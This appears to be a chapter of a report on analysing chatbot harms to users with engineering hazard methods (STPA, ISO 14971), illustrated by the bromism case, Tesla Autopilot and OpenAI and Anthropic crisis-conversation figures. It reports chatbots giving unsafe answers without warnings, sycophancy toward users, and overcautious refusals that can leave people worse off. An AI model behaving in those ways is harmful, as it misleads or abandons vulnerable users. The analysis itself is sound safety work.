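The case file is weakest on benefits, because a person who decides to call a doctor after talking to a chatbot doesn't file a lawsuit or make the news. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, said without being asked directly that Replika had stopped them from considering or attempting suicide. They were volunteers describing their own experience, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate among all users, but it is a reason to worry about a safeguard that ends every conversation about suicide.

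Developers can correct part of this imbalance because they have the conversations that never became news. With suitable privacy protections, they could, for example, take a random sample of chats in which someone mentions stopping a prescribed drug, and code the helpful replies in the same six fields as the harmful ones. Even then, they often wouldn't learn the outcome, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or died.

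## Tracing how a misunderstanding leads to injury

A case file records what a user believed and what happened afterwards. To prevent similar cases, an analyst also has to work out where the belief came from, why it seemed sensible, and when something could have corrected it. Human-factors engineers, who study how people use equipment, have worked on such questions for decades, mostly with aircraft, cars and medical devices. Many of their methods can be applied to chatbots, though some fit badly.

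### Describing the users

Developers begin by writing user profiles, short descriptions of the people who will use the product. For a chatbot, five fields cover most of the relevant information about a user. Each can change the meaning of a question such as "What can I use instead of salt?"

| Field | What to record | How it could matter for the salt question |
|---|---|---|
| Age and development | What the person can read, predict and resist | An eight-year-old may taste whatever the chatbot lists |
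| Knowledge | What the person knows about the subject, and about chatbots | A cook may not realise that a chemical substitute can be poisonous |
| Health | Illnesses, medicines, disabilities | Potassium chloride, a common salt substitute, can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease |
| Present state of mind | Tiredness, grief, panic, mania, drink | Someone who hasn't slept may read only the first line |
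| Purpose | Eating, cleaning, homework, play | A chemistry student may want the poisonous answer |

Play belongs under purpose because people at play, such as a child pretending to be a wizard, do things for no practical reason.

Vulnerability can be temporary. A hospital pharmacist who has been up for thirty hours with a sick baby is a vulnerable user until she has slept, and a patient coming round from an anaesthetic is one until it wears off. A developer therefore can't rely on classifying each account once as "vulnerable" or "ordinary".

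Profiles are inaccurate when the analyst names a group and fills in the rest from stereotype. "Elderly, easily confused" describes most 76-year-olds poorly, and what mattered about Thongbue Wongbandue was the lasting effect of his stroke. Analysts do better to name the difficulty itself, such as "can't tell whether a stated dose is plausible", which applies to many schoolchildren and history professors. An analyst relying on stereotype would have put the 60-year-old man in the bromide case, described below, among the safest users, because he had no medical or psychiatric history and had studied nutrition at college.

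People in different roles also need separate profiles. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of a robot that assists with breast screening, separates radiographers' errors from patients' errors. Radiographers' errors tended to concern timing, interpretation, attention or overreliance on the automation. Patients moved, misunderstood, felt discomfort or had trouble communicating. A chatbot for families has a similar division between the parent who sets up the account and the child who chats with it.

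### How toy regulators turn behaviour into tests

Toy regulators have gone furthest in turning expected behaviour into laboratory tests. *Age Determination Guidelines* (Richards, Putnick and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes what children can do and like to do at each age. Babies of 8 to 11 months shake, throw, drop and bang objects, and often put them in their mouths. Between 12 and 18 months, children's curiosity "far outweighs their judgment for predicting outcomes or foreseeing dangers".

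Federal rules translate this behaviour into forces. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 1500.51 Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys*, tells testers to drop, bite, bend, twist, pull and press toys for the youngest children. The biting is done by two metal plates, which close on the toy with a load of 25 pounds. For toddlers over 18 months, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1500.52 Test methods for simulating use and abuse of toys* raises the load to 50 pounds. Some of the other tests also change with age:

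| Test | Up to 18 months | Over 18 and up to 36 months | Over 36 and up to 96 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop onto a hard floor | 10 times from 4.5 feet | 4 times from 3 feet | 4 times from 3 feet |
| Twist | 2 inch-pounds | 3 inch-pounds | 4 inch-pounds |
| Pull | 10 pounds | 15 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Press | 20 pounds | 25 pounds | 30 pounds |

The rules ban a toy for under-threes if a piece that comes off it fits entirely inside a small test cylinder, because a child could choke on the piece. As Richards and colleagues explain, if the Commission's staff decide that a toy is for under-threes, the small-parts rule applies regardless of the label. The rule does have a gap, since it exempts toys for older children even when a toddler in the same house can reach them.

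The toy tests assume that a baby will throw the toy, so the maker can't blame the baby for being careless. They also define failure before testing begins. A tester could treat conversations with an AI the same way. An eight-year-old may take a joke literally, repeat a question until the answer changes, or do what a friendly voice suggests. Each behaviour could become a test script with a defined failure, such as any reply that leads the child to fetch matches.

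The scripts would have to come from watching real children, since adults are poor at guessing what children will do. *Investigation of Smart Toys Supporting Statement B* (2023) describes the Commission's plan for two 80-minute sessions in which researchers record how children play with nine toys, including smart toys, and whether the children can use the toys as the maker intended.

American law doesn't yet require any test of what a toy says. ASTM's *F963-23* (2023), the US toy standard, bases its age limits partly on a child's expected mental ability to cope with a hazard. But in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, Peter Feldman, acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, said the Commission has no authority over psychological harm, or over physical harm not directly caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation. If a child burned himself after the teddy bear Kumma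 told him how to light a match, the case might well fall outside the Commission's authority. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026) noted in January that the Commission had issued no formal guidance on AI toys.

The EU's new toy regulation, by contrast, requires manufacturers to consider children's particular vulnerabilities when they assess a toy's safety. The European Parliament's *Toy safety* gives the example of risks from digital toys to children's mental health. The new rules replace the old ones in August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*.

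### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

After identifying the users, the analyst works out what kind of error each might make. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), classified unsafe acts by what the person was trying to do. All four of his main types can occur when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine.

- In a slip, the plan is right but attention fails and the action comes out wrong. A user means to type 5 milligrams and types 50.
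- In a lapse, memory fails. A father forgets to mention that his daughter has already had one dose.
- In a mistake, the person does exactly what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. A user believes that herbal remedies never interact with prescription drugs.
- In a violation, the person knowingly breaks a rule. A twelve-year-old gives a false date of birth to open an account.

The types matter because they need different safeguards. Asking "Did you mean 50?" will catch the slip but won't help the believer in herbal remedies, who will confirm the plan because they think it is right. Reason further divided mistakes into rule-based ones, where a person applies a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit, and knowledge-based ones, where a person has to reason about something new with incomplete knowledge. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes knowledge-based mistakes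 more likely.

Medical device makers use another classification, from the international standard IEC 62366-1. Normal use means following the instructions, or accepted practice where a device has none. Use errors happen within normal use, to people who are trying to use the device properly. Use is abnormal only if the person deliberately departs from normal use and the maker has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the design of the user interface. The twelve-year-old who gives a false birthday breaks a rule deliberately, but this isn't abnormal use, because the developer can estimate users' ages and so still has to plan for it.

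The standard also excludes malfunctions from use error. If an infusion pump displays the wrong rate and a nurse acts on it, the pump is at fault. By the same logic, following a wrong dose from a chatbot is not a use error, but misreading a correct dose is. Many chatbot cases involve both problems, because the answer is only partly right and the reader adds a mistake of their own.

To find the cause of a use error, analysts ask whether the person could perceive the relevant information, understand it and act on it. The small "AI" label in Wongbandue's chat was a problem of perception, which larger type would help with. It would not help someone who reads "industrial use" but doesn't understand how it relates to the kitchen, or someone who understands that they need a doctor but can't act on it because they can't pay for one.

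This is why investigators who find "user error" need to go on to ask what led to it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but it was more useful to ask why they pressed harder in the simulator. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator's software left out that movement, so the pilots kept braking. The remedy was to make the simulator show the dip.

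When a chatbot user is injured, the analyst has to find out why he didn't ask a doctor and whether anything on the screen suggested that he should. It may be true that he should have asked, but saying so, like blaming the pilots for a plane crash, doesn't answer those questions.

### STPA, a method for accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis look for parts that fail, but some accidents happen while every part works as designed. The same handbook describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to clear the deck. STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a four-step method that *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) traces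 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for such interactions between parts and counts people among those parts.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, "hazard" has a narrower meaning than usual. It is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For a chatbot, the loss might be "a user is poisoned" and the hazard "the conversation leaves a user believing that a poison is fit to eat". The analysts then invert the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the conversation must not leave a user with that belief. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because it doesn't specify the condition that must be prevented.

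Modelling the **control structure** means mapping who directs what and what feedback each controller gets. The developer shapes the chatbot through training and rules, and learns from logs and complaints. The chatbot chooses its replies and gets feedback from the user's messages. The user decides what to eat and learns from taste, symptoms and whatever the chatbot wrote. One could argue either that the user directs the chatbot or that the chatbot steers the user. The handbook reserves "control" for purposeful decisions towards a goal, but says that drawing an arrow the wrong way round on the map rarely changes the result. Even a rough map shows that the chatbot gets no feedback about what the user buys or swallows unless the user mentions it.

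**Identify unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts check each one. Here they are for a chatbot that gets a question about replacing chloride, the other half of table salt:

| How the action goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The chatbot doesn't ask what the substitute is for, when the user might mean food |
| Present | The chatbot names bromide to someone who plans to eat it |
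| Too early, too late or out of order | The chatbot warns about bromide only after the user has been eating it for weeks |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chatbot warns once, then drops the subject through a month of recipes |

Each entry in a hazard analysis needs a context, because naming bromide is harmless when a chemistry student asks. A chatbot that always refused to name it would be a worse chemistry tutor.

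**Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts now ask why each unsafe action might happen and why a safe one might fail to work, as when a user ignores a chatbot's warning. One possible cause is the user's mistaken model of the system. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who raises the nose at low airspeed, believing that the automatic throttle will "wake up" and add power. The instruments give too little information to correct the belief. A chatbot user may believe that the system knows the question is about food, that it would have mentioned any poison, or that somebody has checked the answer.

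Design can encourage such beliefs. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) points to human-looking profile pictures, typing indicators and AI disclosures hidden on an "about" page. It hypothesizes that users who encounter these features question medical answers less. This is plausible, but an analysis of interfaces can't measure the size of the effect.

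STPA can also cover psychological injury. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) first lists psychological losses, then checks control actions against the same four categories. The method would suit a chatbot that frightens or isolates someone without physically hurting them.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. They helped develop the method, so their claim warrants some caution. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that an STPA of a modern system gets very complicated and that its results depend on the analyst's judgement. Engineers increasingly ask language models to draft the analysis. This makes the work less tedious, but Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*,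 warn that such drafts can cite safety standards that don't exist.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water that staff offered. Within a day he was hallucinating. He tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

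His blood test was misleading too, showing too much chloride even though he had spent three months trying to avoid it. High levels of bromide register as chloride on the laboratory's instrument. The doctors, with help from poison specialists, worked this out because the other readings didn't fit. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

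Once he was better, he could explain what he had done. He started with sound health advice and ended up with psychosis, and most of his steps look reasonable from his point of view.

| What he believed or did | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|
| He read that table salt is bad for health | Nothing needed to; many people do eat too much of it |
| He found advice only about cutting sodium, and decided as an experiment to cut out chloride | An explanation that the body needs chloride, if he told ChatGPT his plan |
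| He consulted ChatGPT | A question about what the substitute was for |
| He read that bromide can replace chloride, and applied this to his food | A plain statement that bromide is poisonous to eat |
| He bought sodium bromide on the internet | A warning from the seller, which OpenAI doesn't control |
| He ate it for three months and noticed tiredness, poor sleep, acne, thirst and unsteadiness | A doctor, or a chatbot, asking what had changed in his diet |
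| He concluded that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements | The hospital's tests, which did interrupt it |

In Reason's scheme, this was a knowledge-based mistake. The man carried out his plan as intended, but the plan was wrong. Studying nutrition seems to have made things worse, since the doctors write that his history with it inspired the experiment. He had noticed that salt has two ingredients but didn't know what happens when someone swaps one of them.

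The fourth row of the table matters most but has the weakest evidence. The doctors never had his chat log, so nobody outside the conversation knows what he asked or what ChatGPT replied. At least three conversations would fit his story. He may have asked a general chemistry question and received an answer that was correct for, say, cleaning, which the doctors think likely. In that case, the remedy would be for ChatGPT to ask what the substitute was for. He may have said he wanted to eat the substitute, and ChatGPT may have named bromide anyway, which would call for correcting the model's knowledge. Or ChatGPT may have warned him and he went ahead, which would call for a warning that people notice and believe.

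The doctors tried to fill the gap by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the first version of the conversation believable but doesn't prove it, because the doctors report a single response from one model and, judging by the dates, the patient could equally have used GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both models repeatedly, so the test doesn't show what ChatGPT would answer now.

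ChatGPT may not have been necessary to the accident either. Bromide was a common ingredient of sedatives a century ago and may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. Bromide in supplements still causes occasional poisonings. A man who distilled his own water and ate an extremely restrictive diet might have found bromide through a search engine. The doctors reply that a medical expert would probably not have mentioned it to someone looking for a salt substitute.

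Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which say that its services aren't for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users shouldn't rely on the output as their only source. Neither clause fits him well, because he was a healthy man changing his diet and had read other material before he started. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that OpenAI said it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. That is a more useful response, because the prompt would reach users at the point where this man's plan went wrong.

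### Tesla's Autopilot and foreseeable overtrust

Regulators have had to decide whether a manufacturer should be held responsible when users trust a machine too much. Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A driver who looks away breaks the rules and is easy to blame.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first inquiry after a Model S hit a lorry in May 2016. It identified no defect trend and closed the case, but reserved the right to return to it. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closes a later, much larger investigation, which covered 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside about half of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was to blame, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant, leaving 467.

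In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators judged this. They could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

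NHTSA asked why so many drivers had made the same error, and found much of the answer in the design. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control, whereas rival makers used words such as "assist" and "team". If a driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from sharing the steering. Rival systems instead paused and then resumed. Tesla's check that drivers were paying attention was also weak, since drivers crashed while satisfying it.

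In another 111 crashes, the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In Reason's terms, cancelling the steering was a slip, and the driver may then have crashed because they mistakenly believed the car was still steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes most closely, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

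NHTSA concluded that a gap between what drivers expected of Tesla's Autopilot and what it could do had "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and stated in its recall filing that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

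The finding doesn't show that Autopilot crashes more often than people do, because gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain, and NHTSA relied largely on the circumstances of individual crashes. The agency's reasoning is still useful for chatbots. It called the drivers' conduct misuse but found the design defective anyway, because Tesla had encouraged their trust and done a poor job of keeping it in check. A chatbot that writes like a physician, under a line of small print about possible errors, could draw a similar finding.

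### Where the methods fit chatbots badly

These methods assume that someone can list what the product does. An infusion pump has a limited set of tasks, which an analyst can examine one at a time. A general chatbot has no such list, and most requests to it aren't covered by instructions or an accepted practice that would define normal use. Tetteh and colleagues require their drafting tool to fill in an entry for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. Three controllers with five actions each and four types of failure would produce 60 entries, which is a few days' work. For a chatbot, the contexts are harder to list, because nearly any subject can supply one.

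Grouping contexts by what a user might do with the reply is more helpful than grouping them by topic. "Swallow it" covers salt substitutes, wild mushrooms and painkillers. "Stop taking it", "mix it", "go there" and "pay them" cover many other contexts. Such a list will still miss some harms, particularly those that involve no single act, such as a slow withdrawal from friends.

A pump does the same thing each time a nurse presses the same button, but a chatbot may answer the same question in several ways, and each answer depends on what came before it. Investigators who repeat a question and get a safe reply therefore haven't shown that the system is safe. STPA partly addresses this problem because analysts consider only whether an unsafe action could happen, and they assume the worst case. But a language model could produce almost any sentence, so the list of unsafe actions grows too long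 for a team to handle, and STPA provides no way to identify which are likely.

Tracing is hardest when the misunderstanding develops slowly. The Autopilot investigators had video and could measure a misunderstanding in seconds. A belief that grows over weeks of conversation has no moment comparable to a crash, and the system partly shapes the user's state of mind, which the profile treats as a given. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who report a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user, say press accounts leave unclear how often chatbots trigger such an illness and how often they worsen an existing one. An analyst would write a different loss scenario for each case, one in which the chatbot creates the false belief and one in which it fails to detect it.

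Developers can partly address this by repeating the search for unsafe actions at several points in an imagined conversation, updating the user's beliefs and health each time. For the man who ate bromide, the third month may have been the most useful point. If he was still writing to ChatGPT by then and asked about his thirst, skin or sleep, that would have been a reason for ChatGPT to ask what he was eating.

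## Estimating how many users will be harmed and how badly

After working out how a misunderstanding could injure someone, an analyst has to estimate how often it will happen and how bad the injury will be. Medical device makers have a short formula for the probability. It comes from ISO 14971, the usual name for ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019):

probability of harm = P1 × P2

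The probability of harm can be split into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Device makers have conventionally used a single probability, according to a post in *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an online discussion among specialists. The split is useful for chatbots because P1 depends largely on the system and P2 largely on the user.

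Suppose 5 million children use a voice assistant like the Alexa of 2021, and each year 1 in 10,000 of them hears a dare like the one with the coin while a charger, a socket and a coin are within reach (P1). If 1 in 100 of those children tries it and gets a shock (P2), the probability of harm is 1 in a million per child per year, and the maker should expect about five shocks a year. Medical Device HQ's *How to estimate risk* warns analysts against giving the probability of the hazardous situation (P1) as the probability of harm, which here would produce an estimate of 500 injured children instead of five.

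The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, says that incorrect information can't hurt anyone directly. This is mostly true of chatbots too, though a frightening reply can directly distress a child. P2, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, therefore includes the user's decision to believe the answer and act on it. P2 also differs between groups, so an average of 1 in 100 could mean 1 in 20 for the youngest children and close to zero for everyone else.

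Another post in *Probability of Occurrence* says that P1 is hard to estimate and that analysts usually give one number when they should give a distribution. For chatbots, the distribution can be very wide. If P1 is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and P2 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, their product, the probability of harm, could be anywhere from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000.

### Setting probability beside severity

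Analysts then look up the probability and the severity in a risk matrix. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* says that each product can have its own. An invented one for a chatbot might look like this:

| Chance per user per year | Passing upset | Injury needing treatment | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
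| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million | Acceptable | Reduce | Unacceptable |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce |

One hazard can need several entries. For example, the coin dare might injure 1 child in a million and kill 1 in 100 million, and both results fall under "Reduce".

The matrix's rows give rates, which can mislead when a product has many users. The boundary of the lowest row is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10 million, which would mean 90 deaths a year among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, an infusion pump maker using this matrix would expect one death in 200 years among 50,000 patients.

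### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025

The best-known figures for a real chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of each of three problems. It also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per problem and reported how often their replies met its standards. The numbers of people below are calculated by simple multiplication.

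| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1 billion users | Compliant replies in tests, August and October 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 50%, then 97% |

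ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The figures in the column for one billion users are right only if the rates haven't changed, which is doubtful because new users may differ from early ones. OpenAI gave no new rates when it announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users.

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. At 800 million users, the total is between 1.2 million and almost 3 million. These figures are weekly. The yearly number must be at least as high, but how much higher depends on whether the same users return each week.

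Detection errors can greatly distort estimates of rare problems. Suppose 1,500 out of a million users are planning suicide. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The analyst would then report a rate of 0.23% when the true rate is 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives, but it didn't publish its detector's error rates with its estimates. Its user figure for suicide also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hinted.

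### Why nobody should multiply the 9%

The October model fell short in 9% of the test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The rate in real conversations may differ, so 9% of 1.2 million people, or 108,000 a week, may not be an accurate estimate of how many people ChatGPT fails.

The calculation is wrong because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to go badly. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary conversations about suicide include 20 as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails in 9% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the others. It would then fail in about 0.28% of all the conversations. If 1.2 million people each had one such conversation, the model would fail in about 3,300 of them.

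OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its standards as a failure, whether or not it harms the user. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable.

Some of the errors make the estimate too low. The test's 0.28% failure rate is per conversation, but the 1.2 million are people, and a person in a crisis may have many conversations in a week. Someone who has twenty faces about a 5% risk of at least one bad reply, if the failures are independent. People may also be in the most danger during the hard conversations.

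To calculate P1, an outsider would need the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI reported only how much that rate fell, with about 65% fewer inadequate replies on mental health and on suicide, and about 80% fewer on emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) compared tests with real use of Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker, Slingshot AI, employs four of the six authors. They asked Ash 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, and it answered directly 11.27% of the time. They then used a language model to flag any of 20,000 real conversations that might involve suicide or self-injury, and psychologists checked sessions that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The psychologists found three sessions, 0.38% of those flagged and 0.015% of all conversations, in which the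 user mentioned a risk of non-suicidal self-injury and received no crisis resources.

The gap between 11.27% and 0.38% fits the argument about hard tests but overstates the effect. Ash was tested without the separate classifier that shows real users a crisis banner. The two rates also measure different failures, answering a question directly and omitting a helpline. In addition, the psychologists saw only what the language model had flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

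### Newer figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has published more recent rates for its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, the conversations came from one week in December 2025, and another copy of Claude rated them. Severe potential for "reality distortion", such as confirming a delusion, appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, and severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300.

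Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people, so the rates aren't comparable. If 3,000 users have ten conversations each, a rate of 1 in 300 conversations gives 100 conversations with a vulnerable person. Those 100 could come from 100 people who had one each or from ten people who had ten each, and a developer would respond differently to the two cases.

The Decoder applied Anthropic's rates to ChatGPT's audience and estimated that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe potential for reality distortion. This implies a total of roughly 100 million ChatGPT conversations a day. The estimate also assumes that ChatGPT and its users behave like Claude and its users, though about 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development.

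Anthropic also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, at least among conversations that users chose to rate. It couldn't determine why, but the mix of users may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April. About 6% of the users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives, most often about health or work. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Unlike OpenAI's 9%, this 9% describes typical use, so it is reasonable to multiply it by the number of Claude users who ask for such advice. However, it is based on software's grading of Claude's replies and doesn't measure what happened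 to the people who read them.

### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Surveys are better evidence about children than company logs, because children often give companies a false age. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. About a quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly. The figures for single ages are rough, with a margin of error of around eight percentage points if the sample was spread evenly, at about 135 children of each age.

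For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew Research Center used a September and October 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, whom the polling company Ipsos recruited through their parents. Of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed, 64% had used a chatbot, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. But Pew Research Center reports that only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Of the roughly 21 million Americans that age, 12% is about 2.5 million.

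Estimates depend on whom researchers ask and probably on how they word the questions. *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* (CBS News) reports that only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, so a developer relying on parents would undercount users. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes research in which most children said they used chatbots for homework help and when stressed, lonely or anxious. That sounds like far more than 12%, but a worried child who asks about algebra might fit that description without having sought emotional support.

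Young adults rely on chatbots for emotional support more than teenagers do, if the surveys are comparable. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 1 in 10 American adults said in February 2026 that they used chatbots for this purpose. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports twice that rate among adults under 30. A hazard analysis that treated emotional reliance as a problem of minors would miss many of the people who rely on chatbots this way.

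### One reply to a thousand people

A chatbot can't tell from totals like these who sent a particular message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, says Claude should imagine that 1,000 different users sent the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them, so that its replies are "more like policies than individual choices".

Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find. Claude should therefore name the chemicals and explain why nobody should mix them, but it should hesitate over a request for step-by-step instructions. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use the help to harm others, but it can help with tasks where senders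 could do little damage, even if most of them have bad intentions.

The example covers malicious, curious and cautious senders, but not people who misread the answer. Anthropic does list users' vulnerability among the factors Claude should weigh, along with the probability, severity and breadth of the harm.

The method extends easily to naive and confused users. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to lower their dose of an anti-seizure drug, as Bowen Wan did. The table uses invented numbers to show how many serious seizures might follow each of three replies.

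| Senders | Claude writes a full schedule | Claude refuses | Claude explains the danger and asks whether a doctor is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 who are following a doctor's plan | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 who are undecided | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 who are determined to do it alone | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 4 |

Refusing causes harm here because some people who get no answer guess at a schedule. If most of them phoned a doctor instead, refusal might lead to only three seizures and become the safest reply. The ranking therefore depends on what people do after a refusal, which a developer can rarely see in its logs. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. That is good advice about how to reason, but it doesn't determine which reply is best in this example.

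Imagining the people who might send the same message works well for short messages, which many people might plausibly send. After several weeks of conversation, hardly anyone else would have written the same 500 messages, so Claude has to imagine people in similar situations instead.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also argues that users learn which claims get them the answer they want, such as saying that they are nurses, and tell each other. This changes the mix of people sending a given message, so the policy has to work even when users know it. Confused users don't use claims this way, but they would suffer if Claude became suspicious of everyone who claimed to be a nurse.

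### The dispute over what to count

OpenAI called the worrying conversations "extremely rare". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described the same data as millions of people sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Both descriptions are fair, although each of these two groups has 1.2 million people, so the total is "millions" only if they don't overlap much.

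Rates are the right measure for comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one. A user's own risk doesn't depend on how many other people use the product. But absolute numbers matter when a developer decides how much to spend on a fix. If retraining a model halves a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, it saves 450 lives a year among 900 million users, but only one life every two years among a million users. A developer with many users therefore has less excuse for leaving a rare failure alone.

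People also disagree about whether to count harm that a chatbot causes or any distress among its users. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many such people even if it harms none of them. Press reports sometimes miss this distinction. Futurism wrote that 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations "led to reality distortion", but Sharma and colleagues had measured only the potential for it. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper linking extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide, but as in Sewell Setzer's case, cause and effect could run in either direction.

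Even so, a developer can't dismiss distress that was there before the conversation. A bad reply is most dangerous to a person who is already suicidal, so these counts belong in the estimate of P1, but they don't measure P2. To estimate P2, a developer would have to compare outcomes for similar users who received better and worse replies, for example while introducing a new safeguard in stages.

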